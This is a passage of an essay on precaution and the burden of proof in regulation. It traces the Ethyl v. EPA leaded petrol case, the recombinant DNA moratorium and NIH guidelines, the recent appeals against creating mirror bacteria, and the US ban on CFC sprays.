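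All nine judges then reheard the case, and in March 1976 they upheld the rule by five votes to four. Judge Skelly Wright, who had dissented from the panel's decision, wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). He reasoned that to endanger people is to threaten them with harm, even if the harm never happens, as when a hurricane threatens a town and then misses it. Congress had therefore allowed the EPA to act before anyone could prove an injury.

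Ethyl argued that harm must at least be probable. Wright replied that danger depends on both probability and severity, so a small chance of a grave harm can count as much as a large chance of a minor one. He did not need to apply this principle to a remote risk, because the EPA had found a significant risk of widespread lead poisoning, which is a serious harm on any view.

The company also wanted the agency to show that petrol lead was dangerous by itself. Wright gave the example of a person with 30 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood from food and another 30 from the air. On the medical evidence before the court, neither amount would be dangerous alone, but the combined 60 would be. If regulators had to judge each source separately, they could not restrict either one.

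Wright listed practical reasons why waiting for certainty would not work:

- Harm from low doses might take a lifetime to appear, and people had been exposed to current levels for at most 15 to 20 years.
- Lead was so widespread that researchers could not find an unexposed group for comparison.
- Lead came from many sources, which made the effect of petrol hard to isolate.
- Deliberately giving people harmful doses would be unethical.

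The EPA could therefore rely on trends, preliminary data and "suspected, but not completely substantiated, relationships between facts", but not on "hunches or wild guesses".

The EPA formally still had the burden of proof, since lead stayed on sale until the agency made a case against it. The ruling changed what the agency had to prove, from harm to a significant risk of harm, and lowered the standard of proof. Once the agency had made that case, much of the practical burden moved to the companies. Courts presume that an agency's decision is valid, so Ethyl had to show that this one lacked a rational basis, and pointing to gaps in the evidence was no longer enough. The two decisions concerned the same rule and record, so new evidence about lead did not cause the reversal.

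The victory was narrow, and different judges could easily have decided otherwise. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that June. According to *Ethyl lead gas history*, none of the lawyers in the lawsuits knew about the dispute of the 1920s, although Wright's opinion mentioned that scientists had questioned the additive from the beginning.

### Needleman's study of children's teeth

Herbert Needleman, who wrote the 1998 account of Patterson and Kehoe, was a child psychiatrist who became one of the industry's main opponents. In 1979 he and his colleagues published a study of first- and second-grade pupils in two towns near Boston. Blood tests mostly reflect recent exposure, so the researchers collected the children's shed baby teeth, which store lead over several years. They compared 58 children who had high lead in their teeth with 100 who had low lead, none of whom had been diagnosed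 with lead poisoning.

The high-lead group had an average IQ of 102.1, against 106.6 for the low-lead group, and did worse on tests of attention and language. The researchers considered 39 other variables, including the parents' education and intelligence, but none explained the differences. Teachers also rated the classroom behaviour of 2,146 children. Problems such as distractibility became more common as tooth lead rose, which was hard to reconcile with the idea that lead was harmful only at levels that caused obvious illness.

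Such a study cannot rule out every other explanation, and critics questioned how Needleman had selected the children and adjusted the results. In 1991 the psychologists Claire Ernhart and Sandra Scarr, who had worked as expert witnesses for lead companies, accused him of scientific misconduct. The University of Pittsburgh held a public hearing in 1992. The board found no misconduct but criticised his account of how he had chosen the children. He published a correction in 1994.

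The case against low-level lead no longer depends on his study. In 2005, Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled data on 1,333 children whom researchers in several countries had followed from infancy. A rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of about 4 IQ points.

### What happened when the lead came out

Between 1976 and 1980, average blood lead in national surveys fell by 37 percent, closely following the decline in lead used in petrol. Wright had thought this kind of evidence almost impossible to get while everyone was exposed. Needleman reports that the average for American children fell from 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1978 to 3.6 by the 1990s. Less lead in paint and food cans also contributed.

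Both the health rule and catalytic converters contributed to the fall in petrol lead. About 90 percent of American petrol contained lead in 1976, but new cars with catalytic converters needed unleaded fuel, so sales of leaded petrol would have shrunk as drivers replaced old cars, even without the health rule. The rule made the remaining leaded petrol less poisonous in the meantime. The EPA cut the lead limit to 0.1 grams per gallon in 1986, and a ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles followed in 1996.

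In *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated the accumulated damage. They took blood lead levels from national surveys and inferred levels for earlier decades from records of leaded petrol use. They then applied published estimates of how much IQ children lose at each level. By their calculation, more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had blood lead levels above 5 micrograms per decilitre in early childhood. Lead had reduced the population's combined IQ by 824 million points, an average of 2.6 points per person and nearly 6 for people born in the late 1960s.

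These figures are a rough guide to scale. The earlier blood levels are reconstructions. Blood tests also include lead from paint, pipes and food, so petrol did not cause all of the loss. But the total omits people who had died by 2015, everyone outside the United States, and lead's effects on the heart.

The same researchers applied this method to mental illness in *Contribution of childhood lead exposure to psychopathology in the US population over the past 75 years* (2024). They attributed 151 million additional mental disorders to childhood lead exposure, with the largest effects among people born between 1966 and 1986. One person can have several disorders, so this does not mean 151 million extra patients. The estimate also assumes that the links between lead and mental illness in earlier studies are entirely causal. That is a much bigger assumption than it is for IQ, where the evidence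 is stronger, so the true number could be far lower.

Japan had largely withdrawn leaded petrol by the early 1980s, while many African countries did so only in the 2000s. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, ninety-eight years after the first sale in Dayton. Many small piston-engined aircraft still use leaded fuel.

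## Why did biologists restrict recombinant DNA before anyone was harmed, and what lifted the restrictions?

Critics of leaded petrol spent half a century trying to overturn the presumption that it was safe. While American courts were still hearing that dispute, molecular biologists stopped presuming that their own experiments were safe. By June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, had turned their caution into detailed rules.

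### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

Gene splicing depends on bacterial enzymes that cut DNA at particular points. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), a draft assessment of the rules' environmental effects, describes how scientists cut DNA from two organisms so that the ends fit together, then mix the pieces and let them join. One piece serves as a carrier, or vector, and is usually either viral DNA or a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that a bacterium copies separately from its chromosome. The scientists put the combined molecule into a host cell, which copies the foreign gene every time it divides.

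The usual host for recombinant DNA was *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Laboratories used a strain called K-12, which came from a Stanford hospital patient in the 1920s.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus, and put the hybrid into *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in culture look like tumour cells. Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan that June at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. Fredrickson, who issued the NIH rules, recounts this in his history *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

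Pollack worried that the bacteria might carry the virus's genes into people. A laboratory worker could swallow some, which could then multiply in the gut or pass the genes to other bacteria there, and cancer might follow years later. Swallowing them was quite possible because scientists still sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with only a cotton plug as a barrier.

Some other evidence was reassuring. Makers of polio vaccine had grown it in monkey kidney cells, and some batches had contained live SV40. The available information on several million recipients showed no change in cancer rates, although nobody had yet done a thorough study.

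Berg asked other scientists for their opinions, and that autumn he decided to postpone putting the hybrid DNA into bacteria. In *Biochemical Method for Inserting New Genetic Information into DNA*, Jackson, Symons and Berg (1972) reported joining the molecules in a test tube.

### From a telephone call to a worldwide pause

Berg also organised a meeting on tumour viruses in January 1973 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The participants found no evidence that any of the viruses they reviewed had caused human cancer, but they argued about how much risk their work could justify. Francis Black of Yale suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives that cancer research could save. James Watson, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA, replied that the dead might include people with no connection to the research.

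Gene splicing soon became much easier. Mertz had found that one enzyme leaves "sticky" ends when it cuts DNA, and these join readily to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen used it to combine two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to different antibiotics, and put the combined plasmid into *E. coli*. When Boyer described the work at a conference in June 1973, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The Academy asked Berg for help, and he brought together a small committee in April 1974.

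Berg and ten colleagues, including Boyer, Cohen and Watson, published the committee's request in *Science* that July as *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment:

- making plasmids that could give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to produce toxins
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

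The signers asked only that scientists "carefully weigh" experiments with other animal DNA. The pause was to last until someone had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The signers also wanted an international meeting early in 1975. This was a conditional default, like the suspension of leaded petrol in 1925, but the biologists were restricting their own research rather than a product already earning money.

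### Asilomar, February 1975

About 150 people attended the second Asilomar conference, most of them molecular biologists. Berg chose the scientists. Sixteen journalists came too, on condition that they published nothing until the conference ended. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own, but the participants did not formally discuss it.

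The participants struggled to agree on what was dangerous. One panel proposed an elaborate classification of experiments with plasmids. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, asked its members to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that could cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little. Anderson and his colleague William Smith also presented evidence that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the pause without such detailed restrictions. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, asked whether anyone believed the work could be done with "absolutely no hazard".

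Brenner's main contribution was to promote biological containment, disabling the bacteria and vectors so that they could not survive outside the laboratory. This made agreement easier because scientists could resume work without first proving that the genes were harmless. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers warned the scientists about legal liability and government regulation, which made them more eager to reach their own agreement.

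The organisers drafted a statement overnight, and the participants approved it on the last morning with four or five votes against, including Watson's and Cohen's. The final version, the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), recommended that most work proceed behind barriers matched to the estimated risk. It also advised that precautions be strictest at first and change as knowledge improved, and that scientists still defer some experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

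Scientists at the Asilomar conference ended the general pause. They still presumed that experiments were hazardous, but to different degrees. An NIH advisory committee met the next day and adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

### Matching containment to a guess

In December 1975, the committee proposed permanent guidelines, which combined four levels of physical containment (P1 to P4) with three of biological containment (Talbot, 1983, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*). A P1 laboratory was like an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added restrictions on access and a ban on sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth. P3 required air to flow inwards so that fewer organisms could drift out. In a P4 laboratory, scientists worked through gloves built into sealed cabinets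 and left through airlocks and showers.

The biological containment levels, EK1 to EK3, took their name from *E. coli* K-12. EK1 covered the ordinary laboratory strain with suitable vectors. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the bacteria or the vector and show by laboratory tests that no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the foreign DNA in conditions like those outside the laboratory. They might, for example, make the bacteria depend on a nutrient scarce in nature or make them sensitive to sunlight and bile. EK3 systems had to pass further tests in animals.

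The committee could trade one kind of protection for the other, as these examples from the proposal show:

| Source of DNA put into *E. coli* | Minimum containment |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that naturally exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 and EK2 |
| Viruses that infect animals | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |
| Highly dangerous microbes | No experiments allowed |

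The committee expected a worker who accidentally swallowed bacteria to take in a few hundred or a few thousand. With 1,000 EK2 bacteria, the chance that any could perpetuate the foreign DNA would be at most about 1 in 100,000. But a litre of dense culture can contain about 10^12 bacteria, of which 10,000 might be able to perpetuate it. This helps explain why the Asilomar participants wanted to defer experiments with more than 10 litres of culture if the DNA could make harmful products.

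Scientists could test the EK2 limit, but it concerned survival rather than harm. The ranking of DNA by danger was mostly guesswork. The Asilomar organisers had assumed, for instance, that DNA from warm-blooded animals was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. NIH acknowledged that confidence in the guidelines rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists", because there was so little experience to draw on.

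### Who should have the benefit of the doubt?

On 9 and 10 February 1976, NIH director Donald Fredrickson held a public hearing on the proposal. NIH's *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules* presents the speakers' comments alongside the rules they were discussing.

Daniel Callahan, a philosopher who directed the Hastings Center for bioethics, thought the underlying question was how to establish a proper "policy bias". He asked whether scientists should have to show that there was no harm, or whether the public should have to show that there was. He favored giving the benefit of the doubt to the "worriers". He argued that the research was commendable but not morally required, while everyone had a duty to do no harm.

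That argument works best for research that only satisfies curiosity. If the experiments were likely to produce medicines, delaying them could also leave people ill or dead. Infecting someone is arguably worse than failing to cure them, but that is a difference of degree, so the size of the expected benefit still matters. Callahan himself found the proposed guidelines reasonable and prudent and did not want a ban, so his presumption of hazard was compatible with allowing most of the research.

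Robert Sinsheimer, who chaired the biology division at the California Institute of Technology, wanted more caution because the process was irreversible. He said that vectors would escape and that people would not be able to stop their production as they could with DDT. A bacterium that thrives outside the laboratory reproduces on its own. Irreversibility is a good reason to demand stronger evidence before taking a given risk, though it does not make the harm more likely. Sinsheimer wanted researchers to replace *E. coli* with organisms that had no association with people or animals.

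David Baltimore, a virologist at MIT who had helped to organise Asilomar, defended the guidelines as an appropriate response. DNA had been recombining in nature for aeons, so he thought regulators should concentrate on the DNA that might be dangerous rather than on the act of joining it. Sinsheimer answered that laboratories would create dangerous combinations far more often than nature did. If most of the combinations had already occurred in nature without disaster, that was stronger evidence of safety than any laboratory could produce, but in 1976 nobody knew how often bacteria picked up animal genes in the wild.

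Berg thought abandoning *E. coli* would make matters worse, since biologists understood it better than any alternative and could imagine equally frightening stories about other organisms. Donald Brown, who studied animal genes, said the rules were already too strict. They required EK2 systems for many experiments, but NIH had not yet certified any, so the work would have to stop indefinitely.

The lawyer Peter Barton Hutt took the strictest position on SV40, demanding proof that no experiment could have provided. Because the virus caused cancer in animals, he said, scientists who used it had to show that there was "no possibility whatever" of harm to people.

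Cohen, whose work had helped start the dispute, objected to this kind of burden. Scientists could not prove a negative, because critics could always suggest an untested hazard. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* quotes his complaint that the public had misread the scientists' caution "as implying the imminence or at least the likelihood of danger". *Federal Regulation of Emerging Genetic Technologies* (McGarity and Bayer, 1983) cites a 1978 law review article in which Cohen discussed the burden of proof.

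Cohen's objection defeats Hutt's standard, but not the guidelines as a whole. A scientist who wanted EK2 approval had to show that survival fell below a stated limit, not that nothing could go wrong. The equivalence tests that Adelman recommends work the same way. The committee chose the limit partly because researchers could realistically measure it.

Fredrickson issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. NIH called the hazards "entirely speculative" but acted before finishing its environmental review, because it thought dangerous organisms were more likely to escape without rules. The guidelines applied to work funded by NIH, and an institution that broke them could lose its funding. Other federal agencies adopted them, but industry did not have to comply.

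Some local governments wanted to decide for themselves whether to allow the research. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT while a citizens' board investigated. Its members included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, and none of them had previously known anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules with a few additions. The council agreed in February 1977. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject that year, but none reached the floor of either chamber.

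### Testing a danger without creating it

Scientists had ruled out as too dangerous the very experiments that could show whether the danger was real. Fredrickson describes this as a painful problem for the experts at Asilomar. The problem could have kept a presumption of hazard in place indefinitely, just as the lack of independent research had protected the presumption that lead was safe.

Scientists could learn a good deal about the risk without breaking the rules. At the 1976 hearing, the microbiologist Roy Curtiss divided the risk into the probabilities that an organism would escape, that it would then survive, and that it would do harm. All three have to happen, so the overall risk is small if any one of the probabilities is very small. Researchers could study escape and survival using bacteria with harmless DNA. In earlier studies, people and calves had swallowed large doses of E. coli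 K-12, and the bacteria had usually failed to settle in the gut.

Experts who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not turn it into a disease-causing organism. Curtiss had been one of the strongest supporters of tight controls, but according to McGarity and Bayer, his own research on the risks changed his mind, and he told Fredrickson so in April 1977.

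Pollack's specific fear about a tumour virus remained. Philip Handler, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, had suggested at the hearing that NIH test the most worrying experiments in P4 laboratories. Wallace Rowe, an NIH virologist, had also called for tests. Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues then ran the tests in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and published the results in *Science* in 1979.

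The researchers replaced SV40 with polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice and can cause tumours in newborn rodents. There was no evidence that polyoma infected people, so they could create the feared combination of a tumour virus and a gut bacterium with much less risk to themselves. They put the virus's complete DNA into *E. coli*, fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others, and looked for antibodies that would reveal an infection. The doses were far larger than the few thousand bacteria a worker might swallow.

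Bacteria that carried the viral DNA on a plasmid did not infect the mice by either route. Plasmids with a single copy of the viral DNA were not infectious either, but the viral DNA became infectious again when the researchers cut it out with an enzyme. This showed that the bacteria had copied it intact. The negative result was informative because polyoma infects mice easily.

The one exception was a bacterial virus vector carrying two copies of the polyoma DNA end to end. Injecting it infected some mice, though much less efficiently than polyoma itself did. A mouse cell can splice one complete viral genome out of two adjacent copies.

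Critics, including the scientists Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon, focused on this exception. They argued that the results should be compared with ordinary *E. coli*, which cannot give anyone polyoma, so even an inefficient infection was a new hazard. The experiments also tested only one virus and could not show what would happen if gut bacteria began to make a hormone or a toxin. These were fair objections to treating the results as proof that all gene splicing was safe. But the infections required an unusual construction and an injection, and the route Pollack had feared, through bacteria in the gut, produced no infection even at high doses.

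### How the rules came off, and what they cost

NIH made its first major revision of its rules on 22 December 1978, before the polyoma papers came out. It lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted some of the least worrying altogether. The Falmouth consensus and the data on K-12 influenced this decision more than the polyoma results could have. NIH also added more members from outside science to its advisory committee and set up a procedure that let anyone propose changes. It then revised the rules about every three months, and by August 1982 had exempted many more kinds of experiment. Some scientists wanted to drop nearly all the requirements, but after strong public comment NIH kept a reduced set.

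According to Talbot, thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones by 1983 without demonstrating any hazard. That record is good evidence that most clones are not dangerous in ways that people would notice quickly. It is weaker evidence about the experiments that caused the most concern, because the rules had prohibited them or confined them to a few special laboratories.

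The restrictions hindered research. The general pause lasted about seven months, and the strict rules lasted almost four years after that. Scientists had to find places in scarce high-containment laboratories. In 1978, Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard took its attempt to clone the human insulin gene to a P4 laboratory in England. Distillations, a history of science magazine, reports that Watson called the moratorium "a silly emotional response" and that by 1977 the controversy had left Berg with hardly any time for research.

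Even so, other researchers got bacteria to make the hormone somatostatin in 1977 and human insulin in 1978, while the strict rules were still in force. Diabetics already had insulin from pigs and cattle, so a short delay probably did them little harm. The losses to basic research are harder to estimate, since nobody can count the discoveries scientists would have made sooner.

Berg's original decision looks reasonable on the evidence he had. SV40 caused tumours in animals, K-12 came from a human gut, and he could postpone one part of one experiment without losing much. The broader rules are harder to defend, particularly for ordinary animal genes. Some of the evidence that later justified relaxing them was available at Asilomar, but the organisers had invited mainly molecular biologists and left little time to consider it. Having more infectious disease specialists at the meeting might have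 shortened the restrictions without making anyone less safe.

### Mirror bacteria

Biologists have recently adopted a similar presumption about mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many biological molecules can take two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. Natural proteins use left-handed amino acids, and natural DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and other predators that normally limit bacterial populations might be unable to attack it.

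In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* quotes their statement that they could not rule out a mirror bacterium spreading through many ecosystems and killing a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They asked that nobody create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that doing so would not pose extraordinary dangers. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, some of them had previously worked towards mirror life, and they believed that nobody was still trying to make a mirror bacterium.

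The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025) compares this appeal with the moratorium of the 1970s. Both groups acted before any harm had occurred, but the new request has no deadline and puts a heavier burden on anyone who wants to proceed. The danger is also harder to test. Rowe and Martin could use a mouse virus as a stand-in for a human danger, whereas a living mirror bacterium might be dangerous to almost everything. Scientists can study how immune systems respond to separate mirror molecules, but better evidence may require tools that would also help someone build the organism. Longterm Wiki's *Gap consolidation of the mirror life evidence base* describes work on this dilemma by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

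At present, we would lose little by giving up mirror bacteria. Mirror versions of proteins could make useful drugs because they seem to last longer in the body (BBC Science Focus), but chemists can make them without a living mirror cell. Most of the disagreement is therefore about research that falls between making mirror proteins and making mirror bacteria. In *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025) call for a more nuanced public discussion of these earlier technologies, including their benefits.

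Support for the appeal has grown since 2024, mostly through recommendations. Nearly 100 experts endorsed a similar statement in February 2025 after a meeting called the Spirit of Asilomar, according to ECOticias. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on making mirror cells. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for government action. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that any lasting agreement would have to include China.

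In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, because laboratories had already built several of the basic parts. *Mirror Image Biology* (National Academies, 2026), a workshop record, lists open questions, including how to detect a mirror organism. In November, Nield (2026) reported in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that detection may now be possible, although mirror life was still hypothetical.

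## How did the United States ban CFC sprays before ozone loss had been measured?

In 1974, two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would destroy ozone. Nobody could test this on the ozone layer the way Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin could test a feared bacterium on mice in a sealed laboratory. The Earth has only one ozone layer, and its ozone varies so much naturally that a man-made loss of a few percent could go unnoticed for years. American regulators had to act on a theory or wait until the loss was large enough to see. They banned most CFC sprays in 1978, ten years before scientists established that CFCs had thinned the ozone layer.

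CFCs had seemed unusually safe. Thomas Midgley, who had led General Motors' research on leaded petrol, helped to develop them in the late 1920s to replace poisonous or flammable refrigerants. Manufacturers later used them to propel hair spray, blow plastic foam and clean electronics. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator of the treaty that eventually restricted CFCs, recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that they had passed all the usual industrial tests, but that nobody had considered what they might do thirty miles up.

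### How a spray can could destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, which begins between 8 and 16 kilometres up. Ultraviolet light from the sun continually creates ozone there by splitting ordinary oxygen molecules into single atoms, which join other oxygen molecules. Natural reactions destroy ozone at about the same rate, so any additional destruction lowers the average amount. When there is less ozone, more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer reaches the ground.

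In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, who were studying rocket exhaust at the University of Michigan, proposed that chlorine could destroy ozone in a chain reaction. They knew of no large source of chlorine at that height. But the British scientist James Lovelock had found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what would happen to them and published the answer in June 1974:

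1. CFCs hardly react with anything in the lower atmosphere and hardly dissolve in water, so rain does not remove them.
2. Over several years, the movement of the air carries them up into the stratosphere.
3. Above about 25 kilometres, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms.
4. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, leaving ordinary oxygen and forming chlorine monoxide: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
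5. The chlorine monoxide meets a single oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The last two reactions together turn one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom into two oxygen molecules and release the chlorine atom, which can then react with more ozone. It may destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it reacts with a gas such as methane to form hydrogen chloride, which eventually drifts down and washes out in rain.

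By mid-1975 scientists had confirmed only part of this sequence in the atmosphere. They had found CFCs in the lower air in roughly the amounts that manufacturers had released, and had detected one of the two main types, CFC-11, in the stratosphere. According to Schulz, laboratory experiments had shown that ultraviolet light frees chlorine from CFCs and that the chlorine breaks down ozone. But nobody had observed either process in the stratosphere. The theory could still have been wrong if natural chlorine there far exceeded the amount from CFCs, or if some unknown process removed the chlorine.

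Ozone measurements could not settle the question. Over the northern hemisphere, ozone had apparently risen by 5 to 10 percent between 1955 and 1970 and then fallen by 1 or 2 percent, probably for natural reasons. The best estimate was that CFCs had so far reduced ozone by between 0.5 and 1 percent.

### The task force of June 1975

In January 1975 the government set up the Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere, with members from more than a dozen agencies. Its report, *Fluorocarbons and the Environment* (1975), included a careful argument about when regulators should act on a theory.

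The task force thought regulators could not wait for the first injuries from CFCs, as they can with faulty machines and contaminated food, which hurt people quickly. People might not worry about an invisible danger, so a lack of public concern was poor evidence that the risk was acceptable. Many of those harmed would be born long after the people who had used the sprays. Scientists could not confidently attribute ozone loss to human activity until a loss of 5 to 10 percent had lasted several years. Even if all releases then stopped, the loss would keep growing for about a decade, and ozone might take a century or more to recover.

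The task force concluded that once regulators had reasonable assurance that the effects would occur, they should "treat the potential future effects as if they were occurring today". It still wanted great caution about "relatively unsupported hypotheses". That caution is important because the argument from delay shows only that waiting for proof is harmful, which does not make a theory more likely to be true. The task force believed the ozone theory because the chemistry worked in the laboratory and several scientists had independently calculated similar losses. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, since they could all have left out the same reaction.

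The task force recommended restricting the two main CFCs by default, unless new evidence removed the concern. They would be allowed only in sealed, recycled systems, in uses that released nothing, and for topping up existing refrigerators and air conditioners. If the National Academy of Sciences confirmed the assessment within the next year, agencies should start writing rules that could take effect by January 1978, about two and a half years away.

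Schulz wondered why the agencies should wait for the Academy, which was reviewing existing research rather than doing experiments. He suspected that the wait was a compromise between agencies that wanted to act and others that wanted proof of harm. He may have been right, but the wait also gave other scientists time to look for mistakes, and they found an important omission.

### Innocent, guilty or on bail

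The chemical industry accused the task force of prejudging the matter. By Schulz's account, it argued that CFCs must be presumed innocent until someone conclusively proved them guilty. DuPont, the largest producer, asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for more research. *There's Money in the Air*, a study of DuPont's strategy by Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), reports that the company also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat.

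DuPont repeated the promise in a New York Times advertisement on 30 June 1975, quoted in *Du Pont*, a case study critical of the company. It said it would stop making the offending compounds if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. Like Robert Kehoe's 1925 promise about leaded petrol, this left the company to decide what evidence would count.

In autumn 1974, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) for an immediate ban on CFC sprays. The commission deferred its answer, then refused in July 1975 for lack of evidence, according to *Additional Dates of Interest*, an online chronology.

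The industry emphasised the cost of restrictions. One DuPont estimate put the number of American jobs related to CFCs at more than 200,000, and another at about a million. Only about 4,000 people actually made the chemicals, and the task force did not expect most of the others to lose their jobs. A cosmetics company, for example, could still sell deodorant as a stick or a roll-on.

Many customers stopped buying CFC sprays before the government acted. In June 1975 Oregon became the first state to ban the sprays, and Johnson Wax, a large manufacturer of household products, announced it would stop using CFCs in its own. Other companies followed. American CFC releases from sprays fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, before any federal ban.

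### The Academy advises a short wait

In September 1976, two groups from the National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions at the 1973 rate would eventually destroy about 7 percent of the ozone, and thought the true figure was probably between 2 and 20 percent. According to Physics Today's *Academy delays decision on fluorocarbon regulation*, the estimate would have been about 1.85 times as high without a recent discovery by Rowland, Molina and a colleague. They found that chlorine monoxide can combine with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate, which temporarily ties up the chlorine.

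The Academy's committee advised the government to take up to two years to improve the data, then to regulate selectively if a loss of more than a few percent remained a major possibility. John Tukey, the statistician who chaired it, stressed that two years was a maximum and that regulators should act earlier if the facts became clear sooner. The industry wanted a two-year delay in any case.

The committee had calculated the effect of a two-year delay. Resources' *Aerosol Sprays* reports that halving CFC use in 1979 instead of 1977 would change the ozone loss at any later date by no more than a sixth of 1 percent. The delay might cause fewer than five additional deaths a year after more than a century.

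A short delay would therefore have done little harm, but waiting for a measured loss could have done much more. The committee expected the loss to reach half its final value after about 50 years at constant emissions. If it kept approaching that value at the same proportional rate, and the final loss was 7 percent, the loss would take about 90 years to pass 5 percent, the smallest change that the task force thought scientists could reliably detect. If emissions had grown, the loss would have become detectable sooner, but only because it would have been larger.

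Federal agencies started work almost at once. In October 1976 the Food and Drug Administration proposed a ban on CFCs in hair sprays, deodorants and antiperspirants, and in November the CPSC granted the petition it had earlier refused. At a public meeting that December, the head of the EPA, Russell Train, argued that the government had to begin immediately to finish within the Academy's two years (Train (1976), in *Statement at a Public Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons*). This was sensible, since the agencies could still change their plans if the evidence changed. He was less careful about the science, and said the Academy had confirmed that CFCs do "deplete the ozone layer", when nobody had yet measured any depletion.

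Train had already reversed the burden of proof for pesticides. In October the EPA told pesticide makers to stop using CFCs as propellants unless they could show the chemicals were essential to a product's safety and effectiveness. Makers who refused might lose permission to sell the product.

Also in 1976, James Anderson and his colleagues used balloon-borne instruments to detect chlorine atoms and chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere. This was good evidence, previously missing, that the chain reaction was happening there, but it did not show how much ozone had been lost.

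### From theory to law

In 1975 no federal agency could regulate car air conditioners, industrial refrigeration or the use of CFCs in foams. The Toxic Substances Control Act, passed in October 1976, gave the EPA much wider authority. The following August, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-95* (1977) added a section on the ozone layer to the Clean Air Act. The section required the EPA to regulate any substance or activity that its administrator judged "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere, if the effect "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare".

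The EPA therefore needed reasonable grounds to expect ozone loss and resulting harm, but did not have to show that either had already occurred. Seventeen months earlier, the judges in the leaded petrol case had ruled by a narrow majority that the older phrase "will endanger" allowed precaution. The new wording left much less room for argument. Regulations that followed the EPA's final research report still had to take account of feasibility and expense, and could exempt medical products with no suitable substitute.

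The agencies completed the spray ban in March 1978, mostly using powers from other laws. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) sets out its three stages. Companies had to stop making CFCs for most sprays by 15 October 1978, stop filling cans with them by 15 December, and stop shipping the cans between states by 15 April 1979. Shops could sell the cans they already had. The agencies exempted some inhaled medicines, contraceptive foams, insecticides and sprays for electrical and aircraft maintenance.

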